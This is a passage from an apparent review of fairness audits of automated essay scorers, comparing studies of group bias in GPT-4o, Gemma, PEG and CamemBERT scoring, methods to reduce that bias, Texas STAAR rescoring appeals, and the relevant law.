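Burleigh and colleagues concluded that demographic bias was minimal, but their main analysis cannot support this. They compared GPT-4o's average scores between groups without matching the essays on human score. The largest difference, 0.71 standard deviations, was between Asian and Pacific Islander students and Black students, and the human scores differed in the same direction. These gaps do not show whether GPT-4o gave equally good essays different scores depending on the student's group. The researchers acknowledged this limitation when they suggested controlling for performance.

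Their cutoff was also lenient. They treated a difference as meaningful only if it reached 0.5 standard deviations, so they dismissed gaps of 0.34 for English learners and 0.38 for economically disadvantaged students. They applied the same cutoff to the difference between GPT-4o's average score and the human average for each group. ETS commonly investigates machine-human differences of 0.10 or 0.15, so a scorer could show a difference three times ETS's threshold and still count as unbiased in this audit.

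### English learners

Huang and Wilson compared four scorers on 541 informative essays by third and fourth graders, about 216 of them by English learners. One was PEG, a commercial scorer that combines more than 800 linguistic features with deep learning and was trained on earlier student essays. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The fairness tests used the most detailed prompt, which assigned the model the role of an experienced rater and included five scored essays.

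| | PEG | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK, all students | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| QWK, English learners | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| QWK, other students | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Difference in squared error for English learners | +6.29* | −0.08 | +0.66 | +1.50 |
| CSD | 0.006 | 0.010* | 0.009* | 0.016* |

*Asterisks mark statistically significant results. Total scores run from 6 to 30.*

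The ranking of the scorers depends on the measure. PEG agreed best with human raters for both English learners and other students, but its squared errors were significantly larger for English learners. The three language models showed no significant difference in squared error between the groups. At equal human scores, however, all three language models showed significant differences between the groups, while PEG did not.

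The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it looks, because PEG's CSD of 0.006, which fell just short of significance, is almost the same as Gemini's 0.009, which was significant. A difference in significance does not establish that the scorers differ. If the calculation kept the sign of the errors, the four CSD values correspond to gaps of very roughly 0.1 standard deviations for PEG and up to 0.2 for Claude. The values do not show which group the scorers disadvantaged. Neither does the study's measure of average error, which it describes as the absolute difference between machine and human scores.

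The evidence that PEG was less accurate for English learners is stronger, because the difference in squared error appeared for four of the six writing traits as well as for the total score. But Huang and Wilson did not match the groups on essay quality for this test, so English learners' essays may have clustered at the score levels where PEG was least accurate.

A language model may also score people differently when it recognizes them as learners of English. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o in separate sessions to guess the writer's first-language background and to score the essay. They used 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics, with three scored examples in the scoring prompt. Differences between native and non-native speakers were larger among essays where GPT-4o had guessed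 correctly. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were also larger when it had identified them as non-native.

When GPT-4o committed itself to an answer, it was right about language background 75% to 87% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. Native speakers wrote at least 93% of the essays on five of the six topics, so someone who always answered "native" would have been right more often on the full set of essays for each of those topics. (Guessing race seems harder still. Badola, Zhang and Li, in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, found that language models struggled to predict it from essays.)

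The larger scoring errors also have a simpler explanation than prejudice. GPT-4o probably identifies non-native speakers most easily when their essays contain many mistakes typical of learners, and such essays may be harder to score, whoever wrote them. A researcher could test the two explanations by giving the model the same essay with different descriptions of its writer. Small samples are another problem, since five of the topics had between 26 and 60 essays by non-native speakers. The distance-learning topic supplied 374 of the 561 such essays in the study.

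Yang and colleagues report that an earlier audit of GPT-4 by Yancey and colleagues found no significant variation in bias by gender or first language. The newer result does not directly contradict this, because Yancey's group did not divide the essays by whether the model could identify the writer.

### First languages on English and French tests

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest audit by first language. It tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google, on TOEFL11, a public set of 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed had fine-tuned the model on 480 other TOEFL essays, on two topics that do not appear in TOEFL11. The public data give human scores only as low, medium or high, and the model's QWK with these bands was 0.70.

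Gemma scored essays on a finer scale, up to 5 in half-point steps, so Gayed could compare its average scores within each band assigned by the human raters. German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, and French speakers 0.32 above. Japanese and Korean speakers scored 0.34 below, and Chinese speakers 0.23 below. Speakers of the four European languages outscored speakers of the three East Asian ones in every band. The gap was widest in the medium band, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low one.

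The number of training essays from each language does not explain the pattern. Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but Gemma scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high. Gayed suggests that Gemma may respond to features of the writing that are typical of a first language but irrelevant to quality, or that the three bands may be so wide that essays of different quality fall in the same band.

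The published counts give a rough idea of how much the wide bands matter. ETS's raters put 43% of the European group's essays in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's, so European essays in the medium band are likely to be nearer the top of it. Random rater error adds to the effect. If human scores follow a bell curve in each group and have a reliability of 0.8, a fair scorer whose scores rose point for point with true scores would show gaps of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.25 points in the low, medium and high bands. That is about half of the reported gap in the first two bands and most of it in the third. The rest could come from bias or from a model that pulls scores toward the average for similar-looking essays.

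Reversing the comparison, as Cleary's rule requires, changes the conclusion. Of the European group's essays that Gemma placed in the medium band, the human raters had placed about 18% in the high band and 7% in the low band. For the East Asian group, the figures were 13% and 7%. At the same machine band, European essays thus had slightly higher human scores. By this standard Gemma was not too generous to European writers, at least in the band where it put most essays. (Gemma's medium band is wide too, so this comparison is as rough as the other.)

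Gayed also describes an audit by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection and tested it on 220 essays each from Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model gave all four groups higher scores than the raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers, with an SMD of 0.29. Part of that difference is common to all four groups. The additional difference for German speakers agrees with Gayed's result, but some combinations of language and proficiency level had as few as four essays.

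A French audit found much less. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, built eight scorers for the TCF, a French proficiency test that people take for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. All eight use CamemBERT, a French-language model related to BERT, and seven also use linguistic features. The researchers compared the scorers' accuracy, their average error and the scores they gave to essays with equal human scores across gender, the language candidates use most and writing task. They found no bias on any of the three measures in either the main set of 27,683 essays or a second set of 961.

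The study's design makes this result more informative than a simple failure to find a difference. Between 9 and 55 raters scored each of the 961 essays, so averaging removed most of the random rater error. The researchers also sampled the main set to balance proficiency levels and languages. If this gave the language groups similar score distributions, it removed most of the false gaps that rater error and compressed scales create. The automated scorers were also accurate (QWK of about 0.9), which leaves less room for large group differences.

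Some effects did appear among the 791 essays on which two raters had disagreed by two levels, where language explained up to 20% of the variance in squared errors and 11% at equal human scores. Wilkens and colleagues call these effects small, but Loukina and colleagues had found a CSD of about 0.21 for a simulated scorer that ignored what test takers said. A better reason to discount the effects is that they could be due to chance. Wilkens and colleagues trained each design ten times and tested it each time on a different tenth of the data, so each test set would have had only about 79 of these essays. With eight language groups in a set that small, a perfectly fair scorer would average an *R*² of 0.09 and exceed 0.15 about one time in ten.

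The audit could also miss unfairness to groups that nobody recorded. Among the essays with severe scoring errors, the researchers found one whose writer had systematically replaced one letter with an accented version of it. A native speaker could read the essay easily, but the scorers could not handle it. The cause might have been an unfamiliar keyboard or an eye condition. If scorers often penalize such writing, they could be unfair to people with certain disabilities and still pass every test that compares groups by language and gender. France Éducation international, which runs the TCF and helped to fund the research, uses its automated scorer alongside human raters.

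### Comparing the results

The next table lists the main audits by what they compared. The only criterion the audits used was human scores for the same essays, and Burleigh and colleagues did not use those scores in their main analysis.

| Audit | Scorer | Essays and groups | What should be equal across groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgeman and colleagues | e-rater | TOEFL essays, by country | Average machine-human difference | Machine higher for Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong |
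| Litman and colleagues | Feature-based, neural and hybrid models | Upper elementary writing, by gender, race and socioeconomic status | Accuracy, average error, and scores at equal human scores | Different biases in each model |
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet | 10,356 essays, about 2,000 by Black students | Machine scores at equal human scores | Female students +0.06 SD, Black students −0.07 SD |
| *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* | GPT-4o-mini, gradient boosting | PERSUADE essays on 15 topics | Chance of each score at equal human scores | Gaps on most topics, the largest where there were about seven essays |
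| Johnson and Zhang | GPT-4o, no examples | 13,121 essays, by race and ethnicity | Average machine-human difference | About −1.1 points for Asian Americans, −0.9 for other large groups |
| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o, with examples | About 5,200 essays, four characteristics | Average machine scores | Asian–Black gap of 0.71 SD, in the same direction as in human scores |
| Huang and Wilson | PEG, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | 541 essays, about 216 by English learners | Accuracy, average error, and scores at equal human scores | PEG less accurate for English learners; small conditional differences for the language models |
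| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o, three examples | 5,592 essays, 561 by non-native speakers | Accuracy, average error, and scores at equal human scores | Larger differences where GPT-4o had guessed language background correctly |
| Gayed | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 12,100 essays, 1,100 per language | Machine scores within the same human band | East Asian group 0.21 to 0.33 points below European group |
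| Wilkens and colleagues | Eight CamemBERT models | 27,683 essays and another 961 | Accuracy, average error, and scores at equal human scores | No consistent bias |

None of the results in the table comes from Cleary's regression. Matta and colleagues ran that regression on writeAlizer, but with state test results as the criterion. Most of the audits in the table compare average errors or compare essays with equal human scores. If auditors published a table of each group's human scores against its machine scores, readers could make both comparisons, as the rough calculation for Gemma illustrates.

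### Why the results disagree

The opposite findings for East Asian writers on the TOEFL may result largely from the different measures used. Bridgeman and colleagues compared average scores, while Gayed compared essays that human raters had placed in the same band. In TOEFL11, the Japanese, Korean and Chinese groups all have a smaller share of high-band essays than the collection as a whole. Compression and rater error could therefore produce both findings without any first-language bias, as they probably did for Korean and Chinese speakers in Loukina and colleagues' audit of spoken English. Even so, e-rater could still have a real problem with memorized paragraphs, and Gemma could still have a first-language effect.

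Scorers are easiest to compare when one study tests several of them on the same essays. The best evidence of this kind comes from Litman and colleagues and from Huang and Wilson, whose scorers differed in which measures they failed. Comparisons across studies are less reliable because the tasks can differ. According to The Hechinger Report, a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition gave Asian Americans higher scores than human raters did on reading comprehension answers. GPT-4o gave them lower scores than human raters did, but on argumentative essays, so the difference may come from the task and not the model.

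A model's scoring also depends on its prompt. In Huang and Wilson's study, adding a rater's role and five scored essays to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's QWK from 0.30 to 0.69 and GPT-4o's from 0.46 to 0.72. An audit of GPT-4o with only a scoring guide may therefore reveal little about the same model with good examples, and a school that changes its prompt needs a new audit.

The French result could differ from the others partly because of the raters, since the French researchers had far better human scores for part of their data. The American audits can confirm one another only to a limited extent, because four of the audits in the table used PERSUADE essays and the same human scores. Any bias those raters shared would have distorted the results of all four.

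Small samples explain the most extreme results, such as the gaps of 0.75 and 0.91 on a topic with about seven test essays. They also make the findings for non-native speakers uncertain on most of Yang and colleagues' topics. The groups were large in the main results for GPT-4o prompted without examples and for Gemma, so small samples cannot explain those gaps. It is unclear how much of each would remain if the auditors compared essays of truly equal quality.

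Even the audits published in 2026 also tested older models: Gemma 3, CamemBERT and DistilBERT were all released in 2025 or earlier. Newer language models may be more accurate and compress scores less, which would shrink some of these gaps, but they could also have group differences that the older models lacked.

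## Acting on a difference between groups

A testing program that finds a difference between groups can gather more evidence, change some scores, change the scorer or stop using it. The right response depends on the cause of the difference. A change that reduces one difference between groups can increase another.

| Response | Evidence it needs | What it can improve | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
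| Collect more data | A confidence interval that includes both no gap and a serious one | No score directly, but the program learns which comparisons fail | Nothing, except that students keep the same scores meanwhile |
| Rescore by hand | Signs that raters judge the group's essays better than the machine does | Average error, and scores at equal quality | Equal treatment, if only one group gets the raters' standard |
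| Remove or reweight features | Signs that a feature lowers scores for reasons outside the rubric | Scores at equal quality | Accuracy, and Cleary's rule if the feature helped to predict human scores |
| Retrain | Signs of too few training essays from the group, or of biased ratings | Whatever the new training rewards, often scores at equal human scores | Cleary's rule, if the groups' average human scores differ |
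| Send some essays to human raters | Proof that the selection rule finds the essays with errors | Accuracy on those essays | Equal treatment, if the rule selects one group more often |
| Stop using the scorer | A serious gap that repairs do not fix, and a better alternative | Every comparison that only the machine fails | Cost and speed; any rater bias remains |

### Finding the cause before changing the scorer

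Blind rescoring by experts can help locate the cause. If the experts agree with the original raters, the error is probably in the machine. If they give focal writers higher scores than the raters did, the ratings may be biased, and retraining on them would not help.

Rescoring only one group's essays can create a new difference. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored most groups about 0.9 points lower than human raters did. A school that used it for most students but sent English learners' essays to human raters would give English learners about 0.9 points more than equally good writers.

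Removing a feature often removes only part of its effect. Suppose a scorer subtracts 0.2 points for each standard deviation of a dialect feature, and focal writers average one standard deviation higher on that feature. They also average 0.8 standard deviations higher on sentence length, which correlates 0.8 with the dialect feature. If the developer deletes the dialect feature and refits the model to the same ratings, the weight on sentence length falls by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 points per standard deviation. Focal writers therefore still lose 0.16 × 0.8, or about 0.13 points. If the rubric rewards the deleted feature, as many rubrics reward correct spelling, deleting it also makes the scorer less accurate for everyone.

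In spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency, Texas sent human raters a random sample of answers from its state tests, known as STAAR, along with answers that had unusual wording or scores and answers on which the scoring engine's confidence fell below the 10th percentile. The human score then replaced the engine's. A statistical model estimates the confidence by predicting whether the engine's score will match the final human score. If the engine and the raters share a bias, their scores match, so confidence stays high and the confidence cutoff does not send the essay to a rater.

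Having raters rescore a random sample of essays does little to reduce a gap between groups. If the engine scores the focal group's essays 0.2 points too low and unbiased raters rescore a random quarter of them, the group's average is still 0.15 points too low. Sending every essay near the pass mark to raters would protect more students from wrongly failing, although it might hardly change the group's average.

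### Adding synthetic answers by strong English learners

Developers can also change what the scoring model learns. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners in the training data. On the California Science Test, which scores eighth graders' short answers from 0 to 2, typically fewer than 4% of English learners' answers to a question got the top score. A model trained to minimize its average error over all answers learns little from so few examples, and may treat the phrasing of strong native speakers as a sign of a strong answer.

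BRIDGE adds synthetic answers to the training data. GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a student who is not an English learner and rewrites it in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model, trained to distinguish real answers from synthetic ones, then discards the rewritten answers that look artificial. The researchers gave the remaining answers the top score and added 20 of them for each question.

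The method was tested on five questions, using a BERT model trained on only 1% of the available training answers to imitate a small testing program. The main measure was how much the model widened the gap in top scores between groups. If humans give the top score to 8% of English learners and 30% of other students, and the model gives it to 7% and 30%, the model has widened the gap by one percentage point.

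Without BRIDGE, the model widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 points, or 1.2 on average. BRIDGE reduced the average to 0.7. The reduction was clearest on two questions, but on another the gap grew slightly, from 1.56 to 1.70 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Adding 20 real answers by high-scoring English learners reduced the average to 0.9, so the synthetic answers worked about as well as real ones.

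The measure compares how many top scores each group gets but does not show whether the right students get them. Suppose 80 of 1,000 English learners deserve the top score. A model that gives it to 60 of those 80 and to 20 English learners with weaker answers awards the right number of top scores, but it underscores a quarter of the students who deserve one. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for one question, the model stopped underscoring strong English learners, but the result does not establish this. The result also may not carry over to essays, as they acknowledge, because BRIDGE assumes that an answer's style does not affect its score.

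### Training on matched pairs of essays

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026), Kevin Fan and Eric Yun of Johns Creek High School tried a different fix for automated essay scoring. They trained DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, to represent essays with similar human scores in similar ways, whether or not English was the writer's first language.

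The training uses essays in sets of three. The anchor might be an essay by a native speaker. The positive example is an essay by a second-language writer whose human score is within 0.02 of the anchor's on a scale from 0 to 1. The negative example has a score at least 0.20 away. The model turns each essay into a list of numbers, and training minimizes

max(0, *d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + 1),

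where *d* is the distance between two lists. This loss is zero once the negative example is at least one unit farther from the anchor than the positive example is. Fan and Yun also used second-language essays as anchors, with native speakers' essays as the positive examples. They then trained a final layer to predict scores.

They measured the gap on a test set of 731 essays from both groups, all with human scores above 0.8. Before the repair, the model scored second-language writers 0.103 lower than native speakers, relative to the human scores.

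| Method | Remaining gap | Reported reduction | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.103 | | 0.728 |
| Give second-language essays about 6.5 times the weight | 0.094 | 8.7% | 0.732 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.071 | 31.1% | 0.701 |
| Contrastive learning without matched pairs | 0.081 | 21.4% | 0.739 |
| Contrastive learning with matched pairs | 0.062 | 39.9% | 0.756 |

*Adversarial debiasing* trains a second network to guess the writer's group from the scorer's internal representation of the essay, and penalizes the scorer when the guesses are correct. If the groups differ in writing skill, the penalty can also remove information about essay quality, which may be why agreement with the human raters fell.

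Matched pairs did better on both measures, but the 39.9% is hard to interpret because about two thirds of the second-language essays came from a separate collection, written entirely by English learners and scored for language proficiency. Rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 does not make a 0.8 in one equivalent to a 0.8 in the other. The difference between the two scoring systems could therefore account for part of the original gap and part of its reduction.

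The method also lowered scores by about 0.03 overall, so some of the narrowing may have come from lower scores for native speakers rather than higher scores for second-language writers. Training also pulls together essays with equal human scores, which favors a small conditional score difference (CSD). If second-language writers have lower average scores, rater error produces a CSD even when the scorer is fair, and removing all of it would make the machine overpredict their human scores under Cleary's rule.

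### Synthetic essays at ETS

Badola and colleagues, at ETS, asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to read five student essays by writers from one racial or ethnic group, guess the group, and write new essays in the same style, each meant to earn a given score. They added between about 1,200 and 3,000 of these to 10,875 real PERSUADE essays and trained a small DeBERTa model on each mixture. They kept the synthetic essays separate according to whether the language model had guessed the group correctly.

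| Training data | Lowest group SMD | Highest group SMD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, correct guesses | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, wrong guesses | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| With GPT-4o essays, correct guesses | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| With GPT-4o essays, wrong guesses | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The original model scored every group too high by nearly the same amount, and the synthetic essays removed most of that shared error. Badola and colleagues describe the resulting lower standardized mean differences (SMDs) as bias mitigation, but subtracting a constant from every score would have had much the same effect. The difference between groups did not shrink with any of the four mixtures. It appeared to grow with GPT-4o, but this could be chance, since the test included only 98 essays by Asian students.

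Essays with wrong guesses worked about as well as those with correct guesses, so the benefit probably didn't come from imitating a particular group's writing. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same 2,000 essays they used to report the results, which tends to make results look too good.

Each of these three studies tested its repaired scorer against human scores from the same collections that supplied the training scores. Without an independent criterion, none could detect a bias that the scorer had learned from the raters.

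### Adjusting scores by group

A college could correct over- and underprediction by fitting a separate regression line for each group. This satisfies Cleary's rule, but applicants with identical records get different predictions because of their group. In the College Board data on students who entered college between 2006 and 2008, separate lines would have made predicted grades 0.19 lower for the average Black student than for a White student with the same scores and high school grades. A college that ranked applicants by these predictions would admit fewer Black students. Cole's rule usually calls for the opposite change, a lower cutoff for the group with lower scores.

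Adding points to one group's essay scores raises the same conflict, and it can also address the wrong cause. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 0.2 points lower than other groups, relative to human raters. If this happened because GPT-4o compressed the scale, adding 0.2 points to every Asian American student's score would give weak writers in that group undeserved points and leave strong writers in other groups with scores that are too low. Stretching the scale for everyone would correct the error without using race.

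In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer may still change the test, or the weights of its parts, for all applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by auditing a scorer before using it than by discarding scores afterward.

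College admissions have no equivalent statute on test scores, but the Constitution limits how public colleges can use race, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 limits how any college that takes federal money can use it. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that automatically gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Court's 2023 decision against Harvard and the University of North Carolina ended most other uses of race in admissions. A separate prediction equation for each race would almost certainly be illegal now, even if it were more accurate. The rules on sex are less uniform, because Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, does not cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges.

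BRIDGE and similar methods use group labels in training but then score everyone by the same rule. They do not explicitly adjust scores by group, but it is less settled how courts would view a developer who chose a model because of its results for different racial groups.

### Appeals in Texas

Schools and parents in Texas can ask human raters to rescore a student's written answers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026, The Texas Tribune) reports that requests on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. Computers had originally given 58% of those scores, and humans 42%.

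The 58% does not show that computers made more mistakes than human scorers, because it depends on how many of the rescored answers each had originally scored. The next table shows the share of scores raised under each of three assumptions. Each request is counted as one answer, and all the raised scores are assumed to come from these requests.

| Share of rescored answers first scored by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
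|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

In spring 2024, the engine alone scored 72.2% of all reading answers. If it alone first scored the same share of the answers that were rescored in 2026, human scores were nearly twice as likely as engine scores to go up. But districts choose which answers to submit for rescoring, so the share may be quite different.

Even the correct share would not allow a fair comparison, because Texas sends human raters the answers that are hardest for the engine to score. A better test would use the answers randomly selected for human scoring, which have both an engine score and a human score. New raters could score them without seeing either score, and could lower scores as well as raise them.

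*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025) reports that appeals cannot lower a score, so ordinary disagreement between raters also raises some scores. In the 2024 random sample, two raters gave an essay the same score on one part of the rubric 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the question. If half of the disagreements go in each direction, a second rating would be higher 13% to 20% of the time. About 21% of requests in 2026 led to a higher score, and districts had presumably picked answers that looked underscored.

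The 2025 results from Dallas are harder to explain this way. The district submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. One possible cause is the engine's automatic zeros. In spring 2024, the engine gave a zero to about 15% of third-grade essays, without sending them to human raters, because they had eight or fewer words or were mostly copied text. It is unknown whether such zeros caused the 2025 increases.

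School districts cited the high rate of score increases in a lawsuit against the state, but lost in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The court reasoned that rescoring can show whether the computer and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. The state's main defense is that changes affected less than 0.5% of all written reading answers in 2026, a figure reported in San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). However, this figure counts every answer that nobody rescored as if its score were correct.

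The appeal totals are not broken down by student group, and the students whose districts appeal are not a random sample. More than 250 districts and charter networks requested rescoring in 2026, but others decided not to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). A request costs $50 if the score stays the same. A Dallas principal told reporters in 2025 that parents at his school, most of whom had low incomes, were unlikely to risk the money.

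Appeals can create a group difference. If a district submits a tenth of its essays and a third of those gain two points, its average rises by about 0.07 points. If the districts that appeal most have fewer English learners, the average score of English learners will drop relative to that of other students, even if the original scoring was fair. Automatic rescoring reduces this problem. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays whenever a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*.

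(In a separate review, about 27,200 students gained credit in September 2026, but for short typed answers that the engine had never scored, as Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, explained.)

The agency's own comparison by group is better evidence. In spring 2024, the average SMD on essays was no more than 0.04 in either direction for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students and emergent bilingual students (the Texas term for English learners). Each group had thousands of essays per question. But the comparison left out answers that the engine had flagged as unusual or given an automatic zero, so it could not detect unfairness in those zeros. Also, its only criterion was human scores.

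The Texas Education Agency estimates that returning to human scoring would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and require four to five times as many raters. Appeals and average differences between groups do not show whether human scoring would be fairer to students. Having experts rescore a random sample of essays from each group, including those automatically scored zero, would be a much cheaper way to find out.

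### What the law requires of scoring programs

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent those biases, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. The Act does not specify a statistical definition of bias or a limit on its size.

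The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A provider relying on the later date needs to confirm that the postponement is in force.

The United States has no comparable federal law on essay scorers. Federal education law requires state tests to be valid, reliable and consistent with professional testing standards. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, but since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination, which an audit does not prove by finding a gap. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

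A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would require developers of automated scoring systems to train them on representative answers, including those of disadvantaged students, emergent bilingual students and students eligible for special education. An independent evaluator would also have to certify that the system showed no "measurable bias" against these students.

That standard depends heavily on sample size. The 2024 random sample for the tenth-grade essay included about 8,800 emergent bilingual students. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.87, an SMD of 0.011 would be statistically significant in a group of that size. In a group of 12 students, the SMD would have to reach about 0.29 to be significant. An evaluator who took "measurable" to mean statistically significant could therefore reject a scorer for a trivial gap in a large group and approve one with a serious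 gap in a small group.
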